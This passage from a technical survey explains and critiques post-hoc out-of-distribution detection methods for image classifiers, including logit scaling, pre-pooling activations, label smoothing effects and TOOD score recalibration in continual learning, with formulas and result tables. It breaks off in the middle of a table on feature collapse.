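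Other detectors rescale each input by a factor computed from its own features, or adjust it in a similar way. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the idea to ReAct, a 2021 method based on the observation that OOD inputs often produce a few abnormally large features. ReAct caps the features at a limit derived from the training data and computes the logits from the capped features.

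ASH (2023) removes the smallest features of each input, and a version called ASH-S also enlarges the remaining ones. SCALE (2024) multiplies an input's features by a factor that depends on how concentrated they are.

Djurisic and his co-authors propose a similar factor for the logits, in a method they call LTS. Let *h<sub>i</sub>* be the features, which are never negative in the networks for which they designed the method. The factor and the score are

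$$r(x) = \left(\frac{\sum_i h_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{top } 5\%} h_i}\right)^2, \qquad S_{\text{LTS}}(x) = \log\sum_c e^{r(x)\,z_c}$$

The numerator is the sum of all the features, and the denominator is the sum of the largest 5%. If a few large features dominate, the two sums are close and the factor is near 1. If all the features are equal, the ratio is 20 and the factor is 400.

When an input has 20 features, the top 5% is a single feature. If one feature is 3 and the other nineteen are 1, the LTS factor is (22/3)², or 53.8. If one feature is 8 and the other nineteen are 1, the factor is (27/8)², or 11.4. Two such inputs with logits of 2, −2 and −3 both have an ordinary energy score of 2.02, but their LTS scores are 107.6 and 22.8.

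The two inputs have identical logits, so the difference comes entirely from the features. LTS is post-hoc, but it adds a measurement of the features rather than only adjusting a logit-based score.

SCALE uses almost the same ratio as LTS, but its factor is the exponential of the ratio rather than the square. Multiplying the features by *r* gives logits of *rWh* + *b*, while multiplying the logits by *r* gives *rWh* + *rb*, so the only difference is that the second also scales the constant *b*. Djurisic and colleagues note that changing the features can slightly reduce classification accuracy. LTS avoids this by using the original logits for classification.

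The table shows their results for ImageNet-1K, averaged over four OOD sets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures.

| Score | ResNet-50: FPR@95 | ResNet-50: AUROC | MobileNetV2: FPR@95 | MobileNetV2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.41% | 86.17% | 62.39% | 84.91% |
| ReAct | 31.43% | 92.95% | 45.02% | 89.47% |
| ASH-S | 22.80% | 95.12% | 38.67% | 90.95% |
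| SCALE | 20.05% | 95.71% | 38.04% | 90.81% |
| LTS | 19.92% | 95.77% | 32.65% | 92.85% |

On ResNet-50, ASH-S had already achieved most of LTS's improvement over the energy score. Combining LTS with ReAct's cap gave an FPR@95 of 19.74% and the same AUROC as LTS alone, so the two methods probably use much the same evidence. On the OpenOOD benchmark, LTS raised the energy score's AUROC on ResNet-50 from 89.47% to 96.47% for far-OOD images, but only from 75.89% to 81.35% for near-OOD images, which are harder to detect.

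### Using activations from before pooling

The features leave out information that the network computed earlier. In many convolutional networks, the last stage produces a grid of activations for each channel, and global average pooling reduces each grid to its mean, which becomes one feature. A 2×2 grid containing 4, 0, 0 and 0 gives the same feature as one containing four 1s, so neither the features nor the logits show that the first grid had a strong peak.

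Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, use statistics of these grids to scale an existing score. In one version, they take the maximum *m<sub>i</sub>* of each channel's grid, cap it at a constant *κ*, and add up the results:

$$\gamma(x) = \sum_i \min(m_i(x), \kappa), \qquad S_{\text{Catalyst}}(x) = \gamma(x)\,S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

The cap stops a few extreme activations from dominating the factor. Adding γ to the score instead of multiplying the score by it can give similar results, but is more sensitive to the settings.

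Another version uses each grid's mean. Those means are the features themselves, so this version contains no information that pooling removes. Comparing the two versions therefore tests whether the activations before pooling add anything. The table gives FPR@95, averaged over six OOD sets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

| Network and ID data | Energy | Catalyst, channel means | Catalyst, channel maxima | SCALE |
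|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 35.50% | 24.85% | 16.59% | 21.05% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 70.21% | 52.93% | 45.96% | 48.10% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 57.48% | 28.42% | 29.89% | 21.89% |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 58.87% | 36.71% | 33.15% | 34.28% |

The maxima helped considerably on the two CIFAR datasets and somewhat on MobileNetV2. On ResNet-50, they were slightly worse than the means, so information from before pooling added nothing, and both versions had a higher FPR@95 than SCALE.

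Catalyst did better in combination with ReAct. Its best result on ResNet-50 was an FPR@95 of 17.02%, from the channel-mean version with ReAct. The paper's headline reduction of 22.25% on ImageNet is relative to SCALE's 21.89%, and the absolute difference is 4.87 percentage points. The 17.02% result still used only the features.

Hassan and colleagues also tested Catalyst on distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a near-OOD task, where it only slightly outperformed SCALE. They suggest that the network's features were probably too similar for the two datasets. A factor that is about the same for ID and OOD inputs cannot do much to separate them.

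### Gains that depend on the architecture

The largest gains above come from convolutional networks, and the same methods can do badly on other architectures. The comparison in *TriScore* includes two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and RegNet, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. The table shows mean AUROC for four detectors, with near-OOD and far-OOD weighted equally.

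| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.63% | 87.13% | 79.78% | 81.53% |
| Energy | 82.68% | 92.09% | 70.70% | 77.27% |
| ASH | 86.96% | 76.43% | 52.38% | 45.55% |
| SCALE | 88.94% | 91.08% | 66.97% | 70.66% |

SCALE did more than 6 points better than the energy score on ResNet-50 but worse on the other three networks. ASH did almost 16 points worse than the energy score on RegNet, so the problem is not limited to transformers. The maximum softmax probability was the best of these four scores on both transformers.

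Djurisic and colleagues also tested two convolutional networks, four transformers, and two MLP-Mixers, which process image patches without convolutions or attention. On the six non-convolutional networks, ASH-S had an AUROC between 15% and 35%, meaning that it ranked most pairs of in-distribution and OOD examples in the wrong order. Reversing the sign of the score on ViT-B/16 would have raised its AUROC from 16.47% to 83.53%, but someone without OOD examples could not know that the sign was wrong.

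LTS performed much better, partly because on these networks it sets negative features to zero before computing the factor. On ViT-B/16, it raised the energy score's AUROC from 74.31% to 83.12%, the same as the unscaled maximum softmax probability. Of the six non-convolutional networks, only Swin-S gave LTS a higher AUROC than the maximum softmax probability (84.87% against 83.75%). On the larger ViT-L/16, LTS scored lower, at 75.33% against 81.75%.

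Over all eight networks, the published average AUROC is 84.19% for LTS and 81.94% for the maximum softmax probability. The LTS average is slightly too high because, for MobileNetV2, it uses the result on iNaturalist alone (94.33%) instead of the average over the four datasets (92.85%). Correcting this lowers the LTS average to 84.01%.

Djurisic and colleagues recommend that LTS use the top 5% of features, after comparing values from 1% to 50% on the same OOD sets they use to report results. This probably makes LTS look slightly better than it is, though using one value for every network carries less risk of overfitting than tuning each network separately. ReAct and Catalyst also need caps to be set. A user who has only ID data can set such values by a fixed rule but cannot check whether the adjustment helps on a new network.

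### Repairing a ranking that label smoothing damaged

The training recipe can matter as much as the architecture. Label smoothing is a common recipe that replaces the target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others with softer values:

$$y_c^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With five classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing gives the correct class a target of 0.92 and each other class 0.02. It often improves accuracy, but Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that it worsens the ranking of predictions by confidence.

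Selective classification, which rejects predictions that are likely to be wrong, is a different task from OOD detection. If a leaf could have either scab or rust, a selective classifier should reject the uncertain prediction, but an OOD detector should accept the leaf because it is a familiar kind of input.

Xia and colleagues trained networks from scratch and varied only the amount of smoothing. On ImageNet, when at most 1% of accepted predictions were allowed to be wrong, the networks trained with smoothing had to reject almost every image. In another test, they mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of images with the most confident predictions, which was 9,088 images. The network trained without smoothing made 168 errors on these, the one trained with α = 0.1 made 470, and the one trained with α = 0.3 made 905.

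The cause lies in how smoothing changes the training signal. Compared with ordinary training, it adds a downward push on the top logit of

$$\alpha(1-P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where *P*<sub>error</sub> is the probability that the prediction is wrong. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.099 for a prediction that is 99% likely to be right and 0.040 for one that is 40% likely to be right. Training therefore holds down the logits of good predictions more than those of bad ones. In the smoothed ResNet-50, wrong predictions tended to have higher maximum logits than correct predictions with the same maximum softmax probability.

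This pattern gives a post-hoc method something to work with. Logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva proposed in 2024, subtracts the mean logit *z̄* and divides the top logit by the overall size of the logits:

$$S_{\text{norm}}(x) = \frac{\max_c (z_c-\bar z)}{\left(\sum_j |z_j-\bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The user chooses *p* by trying several values on labelled validation images. With *p* = 2, for example, two inputs with logits (3, −1, −1, −1) and (4, 1, −2.5, −2.5) have almost equal maximum softmax probabilities (0.948 and 0.950), but their normalised scores are 0.87 and 0.74. The second input has a higher top logit but also a stronger competing class, and normalisation ranks it lower.

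Xia and colleagues report that normalisation greatly improved the ranking in networks trained with smoothing, effectively reversing the damage, while the networks kept their better accuracy. Normalisation had little effect on networks trained without smoothing, where the maximum logit carried almost no extra information about errors.

Their theoretical explanation fits the formula less well. They prove that, for positive logits, adding the same constant to every logit lowers the normalised score without changing the softmax probabilities. But the formula above subtracts the mean logit, which removes any such constant, so two inputs with identical softmax probabilities always get the same score. The useful information must be in how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, as in the example. Xia and colleagues note that the mean logit was close to zero in their networks,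 so subtracting it made little difference in practice.

The recovery concerns errors on known classes, so it does not establish that normalisation would help with unknown ones. Xia and colleagues found that scores designed for OOD detection did poorly at selective classification, and they left the effect of label smoothing on OOD detection to future work.

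## Recalibrating scores that drift as a network learns new classes

In continual learning, a network learns a sequence of tasks, each of which adds new classes, with little or no access to the images from earlier tasks. This section covers class-incremental learning, in which the network has to choose among all the classes it has learned so far without being told which task an image comes from.

A network might first learn to distinguish aeroplanes from cars, then add birds and cats, and continue in pairs through the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Each task adds two logits. Training on birds and cats changes the weights the network uses to recognise aeroplanes and cars, and researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy catastrophic forgetting. Many methods counter it with replay, which mixes a few stored images of old classes into later training. Others use distillation, which trains the network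 to keep reproducing its earlier outputs for the old classes.

### Why new classes get larger logits

Even with replay, images of new classes far outnumber the stored images of old ones. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, suspected that this imbalance mainly affects the final layer. They taught a network the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20, then froze the features and retrained only the final layer on all the images, old and new. Accuracy improved by 20% but was still lower than that of a network trained on all the classes at once, so the features had degraded too.

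Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used the same five steps in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*. After the last step, a network trained with both replay and distillation misclassified 5,326 of 8,000 test images from old classes, assigning 4,314 of those 5,326 to one of the 20 newest classes. Distillation did not prevent this because its loss compares only the outputs for old classes, so it penalises confusing two old classes more than mistaking an old class for a new one. The new classes also had much longer weight vectors than the old ones, which tends to make the new classes' logits larger.

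Both groups correct the logits after each round of training. The method of Wu and colleagues, BiC (for bias correction), leaves the old classes' logits alone and changes each new class's logit to

$$z'_c = \alpha z_c + \beta$$

BiC fits α and β on a small, balanced set of images held out from training. The method of Zhao and colleagues, WA (for weight aligning), needs no such images. It multiplies the new classes' logits by the ratio of average weight lengths:

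$$z'_c = \gamma z_c, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\text{mean length of old classes' weight vectors}}{\text{mean length of new classes' weight vectors}}$$

If the average lengths are 2 for the old classes and 4 for the new ones, WA halves every new-class logit. *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out that γ is unreliable when only a few classes arrive at a time, so it applies only part of the correction then. *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory* (2021) fits a separate α and β for the classes learned at each earlier step, because average scores vary between steps.

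These corrections aim at classification accuracy. They also change the logits from which an OOD detector computes its score.

### OOD forgetting and the confidence gap

ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, studied what happens to OOD detection as the tasks accumulate. They count an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes in any task. Let AUROC<sub>t,i</sub> be the AUROC for images of task *i* against OOD images, measured just after the network has learned task *t*. With *N* tasks in total, the OOD forgetting of task *i* is

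$$D_i = \text{AUROC}_{i,i} - \text{AUROC}_{N,i}$$

In one run, ElAraby and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in five tasks with iCaRL, a method that combines replay and distillation. Accuracy on the first task stayed high, but the energy score's AUROC for that task fell by 35 points. The mean energy of the first task's images had dropped from about 18 to 6, while OOD images scored between 6 and 8. They call this drift in the scores of older tasks the confidence gap.

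Accuracy can stay high despite such a drop because it depends on the order of an image's logits, whereas energy depends on their level. Suppose a photograph of a car has logits of 18 for car and 10 for aeroplane. If these shrink to 6 and 2 and the logits of all newer classes are well below 6, the network still predicts a car, but the energy has fallen from 18 to about 6. iCaRL is a favourable case for showing this because it normally classifies an image by comparing its features with each class's average features, so its accuracy can hold up even when a new class's logit exceeds the correct class's.

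*OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar pattern with iCaRL on CIFAR-100. Test images of old classes often received lower confidence than OOD images, and the network was most confident about OOD images that it assigned to new classes. OOD detection worsened quickly in the early steps and then levelled off, while classification accuracy kept falling.

ElAraby and colleagues argue that OOD forgetting and accuracy forgetting have different causes. They measured feature drift with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks represent the same images. Across continual-learning methods on CIFAR-10, feature drift correlated strongly with accuracy forgetting (r = 0.88, p < 0.001) but not significantly with OOD forgetting (r = 0.365, p = 0.27).

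The second result is weak evidence that feature drift is unimportant. The reported correlation and p-value imply a sample of only 11 methods, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about −0.3 to 0.8. ElAraby and colleagues describe a second cause of OOD forgetting in the features themselves, manifold crowding, in which new classes fill the space around OOD inputs.

### How TOOD recentres each task

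TOOD, short for Task-Aware OOD Score Calibration, is a post-hoc correction for the confidence gap. It first computes a separate energy for each task *t*, using only the set of classes *C<sub>t</sub>* that the task introduced:

$$E_t(x) = \log\sum_{c\in C_t} e^{z_c}$$

An image of a car should have a high energy for the task that introduced cars and low energies for the others. TOOD then takes a small set of stored ID images from each task and averages their energies for their own task, which gives a mean μ<sub>t</sub>. The version called mean shift moves every task's mean to that of the newest task, *N*:

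$$E'_t(x) = E_t(x) + (\mu_N - \mu_t)$$

A second version, robust anchor, also corrects for differences in spread. It replaces the mean with the median *m<sub>t</sub>* and measures spread by the median absolute deviation *d<sub>t</sub>*, the typical distance of an energy from the median:

$$E'_t(x) = \frac{E_t(x)-m_t}{d_t}\,d_N + m_N$$

If energies have a median of 6 and a deviation of 1 on an old task, and a median of 14 and a deviation of 2 on the newest task, recalibration changes an old-task energy of 5 to 12, because both values are one deviation below their task's median. Outliers affect medians less than means, which matters when few images are stored.

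The final score is the largest corrected energy, with an optional margin term that rewards a clear lead over the second largest:

$$S_{\text{TOOD}}(x) = E'_{(1)}(x) + \lambda\left(E'_{(1)}(x) - E'_{(2)}(x)\right)$$

Here *E′*<sub>(1)</sub> and *E′*<sub>(2)</sub> are the largest and second-largest corrected energies. ElAraby and colleagues used λ = 0.5 in all their main experiments. Using TOOD requires knowing which classes each task introduced, but not which task a test image comes from.

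Using the newest task as the reference does not affect AUROC. Any other reference would shift or stretch all the corrected energies in the same way, which preserves their ranking.

The calibration sets contained only 200 images in total for CIFAR-10 and 700 for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, results stabilized at between 50 and 100 images. TOOD can take its calibration images from a replay buffer when one is available, but the network has already trained on those images and may give them higher energies than unseen images of the same classes. TOOD would then correct old tasks too little. Wu and colleagues kept BiC's validation images out of training for a similar reason.

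### Pairs that the shift corrects, ties and reverses

Suppose an old task introduced aeroplanes and cars, and a new task introduced ships and trucks. If the stored images have a mean energy of 6 for the old task and 14 for the new one, mean shift adds 8 to every old-task energy. The table shows five invented inputs, with λ set to zero.

| Input | Energies (old, new) | Ordinary energy score | Energies after the shift | Final score |
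|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (ID, old task) | 6, 3 | 6.05 | 14, 3 | 14 |
| House number (OOD) | 1, 7 | 7.00 | 9, 7 | 9 |
| Street scene (OOD) | 6, 7 | 7.31 | 14, 7 | 14 |
| Truck (ID, new task) | 1, 11 | 11.00 | 9, 11 | 11 |
| Woven fabric (OOD) | 4, 7 | 7.05 | 12, 7 | 12 |

The ordinary energy score ranks the car below the house number. The shift raises both scores, but it raises the car's more, so the car correctly ranks above the house number, with a score of 14 against 9. ElAraby and colleagues write that raising AUROC requires moving ID and OOD scores in different directions, but that isn't necessary in this example.

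The street scene has the same old-task energy as the car, and the two tie after the shift. No other pair of shifts would do better. If we add *a* to the old-task energy and *b* to the new-task energy, the car scores the larger of 6 + *a* and 3 + *b*, while the street scene scores the larger of 6 + *a* and 7 + *b*. The street scene can never score lower than the car, because 7 + *b* is always larger than 3 + *b*.

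The margin term can break this tie because it also uses the second energy. With λ = 0.5, the car scores 14 + 0.5 × 11 = 19.5 and the street scene scores 14 + 0.5 × 7 = 17.5. If the street scene's energies were 6 and 3, the same as the car's, no score computed from the two energies could separate them.

The shift also reverses a correctly ranked pair. The truck originally scores well above the woven fabric, but the fabric gains 8 on its old-task energy and ends up ahead, 12 to 11. The margin term widens this error to 14.5 against 12. TOOD therefore helps only if most OOD inputs that outrank old classes do so because of their new-task energies. Miao and colleagues observed OOD images being confidently assigned to new classes, which suggests that this is common.

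Mean shift is close to BiC. Adding 8 to every old-task energy gives the same ranking as subtracting 8 from every new-class logit, which is BiC's correction with α = 1 and β = −8. But BiC sets α and β to improve classification and changes the predicted classes, while TOOD matches average energies and changes only the OOD score.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

ElAraby and colleagues tested TOOD with five continual-learning methods. Besides iCaRL, BiC and WA, these were DER, which replays old images together with the logits that the network once gave them, and LwF, which uses distillation without stored images. Their main measure averages AUROC over every checkpoint and every task learned by then:

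$$\text{Avg AUROC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\text{AUROC}_{t,i}$$

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this average over three random seeds, for CIFAR-10 split into five tasks. The average weights near-OOD and far-OOD sets equally.

| Continual-learning method | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | TOOD, mean shift | TOOD, robust anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
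| iCaRL | 63.0 ± 1.4 | 65.9 ± 1.5 | 66.5 ± 1.5 | 66.4 ± 1.4 |
| BiC | 68.3 ± 0.6 | 67.2 ± 1.0 | 71.6 ± 0.2 | 70.6 ± 0.3 |
| DER | 69.0 ± 0.6 | 61.2 ± 0.7 | 69.3 ± 0.9 | 68.6 ± 0.9 |
| WA | 74.2 ± 2.1 | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 78.3 ± 2.1 | 78.2 ± 2.4 |
| LwF | 66.3 ± 0.6 | 72.2 ± 0.5 | 73.2 ± 0.3 | 73.0 ± 0.7 |

Mean shift improved the energy score by 8.1 points on DER and 4.4 on BiC, well beyond the variation between seeds. On iCaRL and WA, the gains were much smaller than that variation.

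The large gain on DER is less impressive given that the maximum softmax probability reached 69.0% without any correction. Unlike energy, the softmax score does not depend on the overall level of the logits, so it may be less sensitive to the drift. Compared with the better of the two ordinary scores, mean shift added 3.3 points on BiC, 1.0 on LwF and at most 0.6 on the other three. But with mean shift, the user does not have to guess which ordinary score will work better, at least on CIFAR-10.

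On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, also with three seeds, robust anchor raised the energy score's AUROC on BiC from 65.6% to 68.8%. On WA, AUROC fell slightly, from 71.9% to 71.7%. On iCaRL, it rose only from 58.1% to 58.9%. The maximum softmax probability reached 61.5% there, and two other existing detectors also did better than TOOD.

ElAraby and colleagues report that a version of TOOD ranked first or second in eight of the ten combinations of dataset and method, and that the two exceptions had the smallest confidence gaps. But one exception must be iCaRL on CIFAR-100, and elsewhere they say that iCaRL has a large gap and that the gap is most severe on CIFAR-100.

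### Results with a transformer and on ImageNet

The remaining runs used one seed each. ElAraby and colleagues tried the transformer ViT-B/16 to check that the confidence gap doesn't depend on batch normalisation, which the ResNets in their main experiments use. On CIFAR-10, TOOD raised AUROC by 3.5 points with iCaRL and 1.1 with WA. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and for a ResNet-18 that learned ImageNet-1K in 100 tasks of ten classes.

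| Network and data | Method | Energy | TOOD, robust anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | WA | 60.9% | 68.3% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | BiC | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | DER | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | LwF | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-1K | BiC | 59.2% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-1K | WA | 70.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-1K | DER | 70.2% | 70.5% |

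On ImageNet-1K, TOOD lowered WA's AUROC by more than 4 points. Mean shift did no better, with an AUROC of 65.7%. ElAraby and colleagues call the change marginal, which is accurate for FPR@95, which rose from 76.4% to 77.4% after mean shift, but not for AUROC. The AUROC drop is about three-quarters the size of BiC's gain in the same experiment.

Part of the reason could be the number of tasks. TOOD scores each input by its highest corrected energy, and an OOD input has more chances of a high score when there are 100 tasks. If its corrected energies were independent and normally distributed, the largest would on average be 1.2 standard deviations above their mean with five tasks and 2.5 with 100. Real energies are correlated, so the effect is probably smaller. An ID input's score rises less with extra tasks because its own task's energy should already be the largest. If there is little drift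 to correct, as ElAraby and colleagues believe is the case for WA, the correction does little to offset this loss of separation.

### Does the gain come from recentring?

ElAraby and colleagues compared TOOD with a rule that divides each task's energy by its standard deviation on the stored images, without recentring. Averaged over the five methods and both CIFAR datasets, this rule lowered AUROC by 3.6 points relative to the energy score, while TOOD raised it by 3.1. They conclude that the improvement comes from recentring.

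Rescaling alone is a weak control, however, because it can create new mismatches between tasks. If an old task has a mean energy of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new task has 14 and 2, dividing by the standard deviation gives means of 12 and 7, so the old task now dominates. Mean shift provides better evidence because it only recentres the energies. On CIFAR-10 it did at least as well as robust anchor, so rescaling seems to add little.

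The main results include the margin term, which is not in the formula for the rescaling rule, so they do not show the effect of rescaling alone. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 added 2.4 points on DER and 0.9 on iCaRL, but lowered BiC by 1.1. The gain on iCaRL from the margin term alone is larger than TOOD's whole gain of 0.6 in the main results. If the two experiments are comparable, recentring by itself did not improve iCaRL's average.

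That is surprising, because ElAraby and colleagues also use iCaRL to illustrate the confidence gap, and they report that TOOD recovered most of the 35 points lost on the first task. The first task at the last of five checkpoints makes up 1/25 of the average AUROC, so recovering even half of those points would raise the average by 0.7. Either that run was unusually favourable, or TOOD lowered AUROC for other tasks or at other checkpoints, as it could in the example of the truck and the woven fabric.

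Larger gaps also do not clearly lead to larger gains. ElAraby and colleagues class iCaRL and DER as methods with a large gap, and BiC as one with a small gap because it already corrects its logits. Yet on CIFAR-10, BiC gained 4.4 points and iCaRL gained 0.6. In the transformer runs, WA and DER both had about 86% accuracy on the newest task and at most 30% on older ones, but WA gained 7.4 points and DER lost 0.1. ElAraby and colleagues infer that the benefit depends on the confidence gap rather than on the imbalance in accuracy. They do not report a measured gap for either network, which would have tested this explanation.

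The exact grouping of classes matters little, since splitting each task's classes into smaller groups lowered average AUROC by only 0.5 points. On CIFAR-10 each group then held a single class, so TOOD recentred and rescaled individual logits, much as Jung and colleagues did for street scenes. However, Jung and colleagues keep the class with the largest original logit, whereas TOOD picks the largest value after the correction.

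### Comparison with other continual-learning benchmarks

Correcting the logits for accuracy may already help OOD detection. In the ResNet experiments on CIFAR-10, WA had the highest AUROC (78.1%) of the five methods with the ordinary energy score, although it was not designed to detect OOD inputs. The methods differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of aligning the weights.

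*Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) proposed a post-hoc method for this problem before TOOD. It argued that existing post-hoc scores do not account for the difficulties of continual learning, and proposed correcting the network's outputs without changing its training.

The baseline that TOOD improves on varies widely between studies. Miao and colleagues tested 15 detectors on four continual-learning methods. With iCaRL and CIFAR-100 in ten steps, they obtained an AUROC of 70.35% for the energy score and 67.77% for the maximum softmax probability. ElAraby and colleagues obtained 58.1% and 61.5%, with the energy score the lower of the two.

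Both studies used a ResNet-32 and much the same OOD sets. Miao and colleagues weighted all six sets equally, but weighting near-OOD and far-OOD equally instead changes their energy result only to 70.7%. Averaging over tasks rather than pooling their images does not change AUROC when the tasks are equally large. Differences in training therefore probably explain most of the 12-point discrepancy, which is far larger than TOOD's gain of less than one point on iCaRL. Miao and colleagues also propose BER, a fine-tuning method that trains an additional classifier on frozen features.

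*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 450 combinations of learning method and detector on CIFAR-100. It treated the classes of later tasks as OOD, so an image can be OOD at one step and ID at the next. Simple scores computed from the logits, including energy and the maximum softmax probability, were the most reliable across learning methods.

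The results from Gupta and colleagues support the claim that higher accuracy does not guarantee better detection. With ten tasks, LwF had an average accuracy of 45.6%, against 59.6% for DynamicER, a method that enlarges the network for each task. Yet with the maximum softmax probability as the score, LwF had the higher AUROC, 61.3% against 58.3%. A network retrained on all current and earlier images at every step reached an AUROC of 74.5%, so continual learning had lowered the AUROC of both methods by more than 13 points. Some of that loss may come from score drift of the kind TOOD addresses, but they did not test recentring.

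Detectors that rely on the features did worse. The Mahalanobis distance scored much lower than the simple logit scores with almost every learning method, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to features that keep changing as the network learns. The exception was iCaRL, where the Mahalanobis distance did better than it did on the network retrained on all the images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) combines the classifier's score with geometric information about classes and tasks. It attributes the overlap between ID and OOD scores partly to training that limits forgetting but also lowers confidence on ID inputs.

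## How a network's features lose the separation between known and unknown inputs

A network can also lose the difference between ID and OOD inputs earlier, in its features. Researchers measure that loss using representation geometry, which covers the distances between features, the directions in which they vary and how widely they spread.

### Margin, class variance and effective rank

The margin is the distance in feature space between OOD inputs and their nearest ID inputs. It is hard to interpret without the distances among ID inputs. An OOD input 2 units from its nearest ID neighbour stands out if ID inputs are usually within 0.5 units of their own nearest ID neighbours, but not if that distance is usually 3 units.

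The spread of the ID features has two parts. Let *p<sub>c</sub>* be the share of inputs in class *c*, μ<sub>c</sub> the average feature vector of that class and μ the average over all classes. The covariance matrix of the features is then

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{between}} = \sum_c p_c(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^{\top}$$

The between-class variance measures how far the class means lie from the overall mean, and the within-class variance measures how far inputs scatter around their own class mean. Suppose that along one direction two scabbed leaves have values of 9 and 11, and two rusted leaves have values of −9 and −11. The between-class variance is 100 and the within-class variance is 1, so the within-class variance is 1/101 of the total, or about 1%.

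Two class means define a line and three define a plane, so the means of *C* classes differ along at most *C* − 1 directions. If the within-class variance shrinks to zero, the training data of a ten-class network vary along at most nine directions in a 2,048-dimensional feature space.

Effective rank measures how many directions the features really use. Each eigenvalue λ<sub>i</sub> of Σ is the variance along one direction. Dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that direction's share of the variance, λ̂<sub>i</sub>, and

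$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log\hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

Four eigenvalues of 5 give shares of 0.25 each, an exponent of log 4 and an effective rank of 4. Eigenvalues of 17, 1, 1 and 1 add up to the same total variance, but their shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The exponent is then 0.138 + 3 × 0.150 = 0.588, and the effective rank is 1.80, although the features still vary in four directions.

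Class variance and effective rank are computed from ID inputs alone, so a low effective rank does not show where OOD inputs land in feature space. Much of the disagreement described below comes from this limitation.

### How new classes crowd the feature space

ElAraby and colleagues measured the margin in continual learning by training a network with iCaRL on CIFAR-10 in five tasks and computing the distance from every OOD image to its nearest ID image after each task. The median distance fell 28%, from 2.20 after the first task to 1.59 after the last. The features of the old tasks drifted little, as measured by centred kernel alignment. The researchers attributed the smaller margin to manifold crowding by the new classes rather than to movement of the old ones.

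Their two-dimensional maps of the features show the same process with house numbers as the OOD images. The house numbers lie at the edge of the map after the first task, but clusters of ID images surround them after the fifth. The maps are more useful as illustrations than as proof, because t-SNE, the method used to make them, keeps neighbours together but distorts larger distances.

Some of the 28% fall in distance would have occurred simply because the number of known classes grew from two to ten. Adding points to a set can shorten the distance to its nearest member but never lengthen it. Centred kernel alignment also ignores overall scale, so it would not detect a uniform contraction of the feature space, which would shorten every distance without changing how a nearest-neighbour detector ranks inputs. There is no comparison with held-out ID images to show whether the distances to their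 own nearest neighbours fell by as much.

The detection results give crowding some support. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance had a lower average AUROC than the energy score with all five continual-learning methods, including iCaRL (58.4% against 65.9%) and WA (54.2% against 78.1%). But this does not show that the margin caused the low averages. Crowding also fits poorly with the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, where the Mahalanobis distance did comparatively well only with iCaRL.

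ElAraby and colleagues tested the extreme case with synthetic data. They placed 16 classes as round clusters on a sphere in 16 dimensions, with the OOD inputs in a cluster at the centre. When they forced the class clusters to overlap, which removed the margin, AUROC fell to about 50%. In the CIFAR-10 network the margin shrank but didn't disappear, so much of the separation may have survived.

### Training on a single kind of image

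Crowding occurs only when the set of classes grows. But *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss of separation that can occur in an ordinary classifier when all its training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides of tissue or satellite photographs. Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rarely expose this problem because those datasets contain many kinds of pictures.

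Every training photograph for the apple-leaf classifier shows a leaf, so a feature that distinguishes leaves from cars doesn't help distinguish scab from rust. Keeping that feature therefore doesn't lower the training loss. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, weakens it, as do random colour changes and crops that train the network to ignore style. The network mostly retains the class subspace, the set of directions that separate the classes. Yang and colleagues call this domain-sensitivity collapse.

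The collapse goes further when the images within each class look alike, because the network can then map each class to nearly a single point. When images within a class vary a lot, the network needs to keep more directions to classify them correctly. The table gives the effective rank divided by the number of training classes for a ResNet-50 trained on each of eight datasets.

| Dataset | Effective rank ÷ number of classes | Within-class share of variance |
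|---|---|---|
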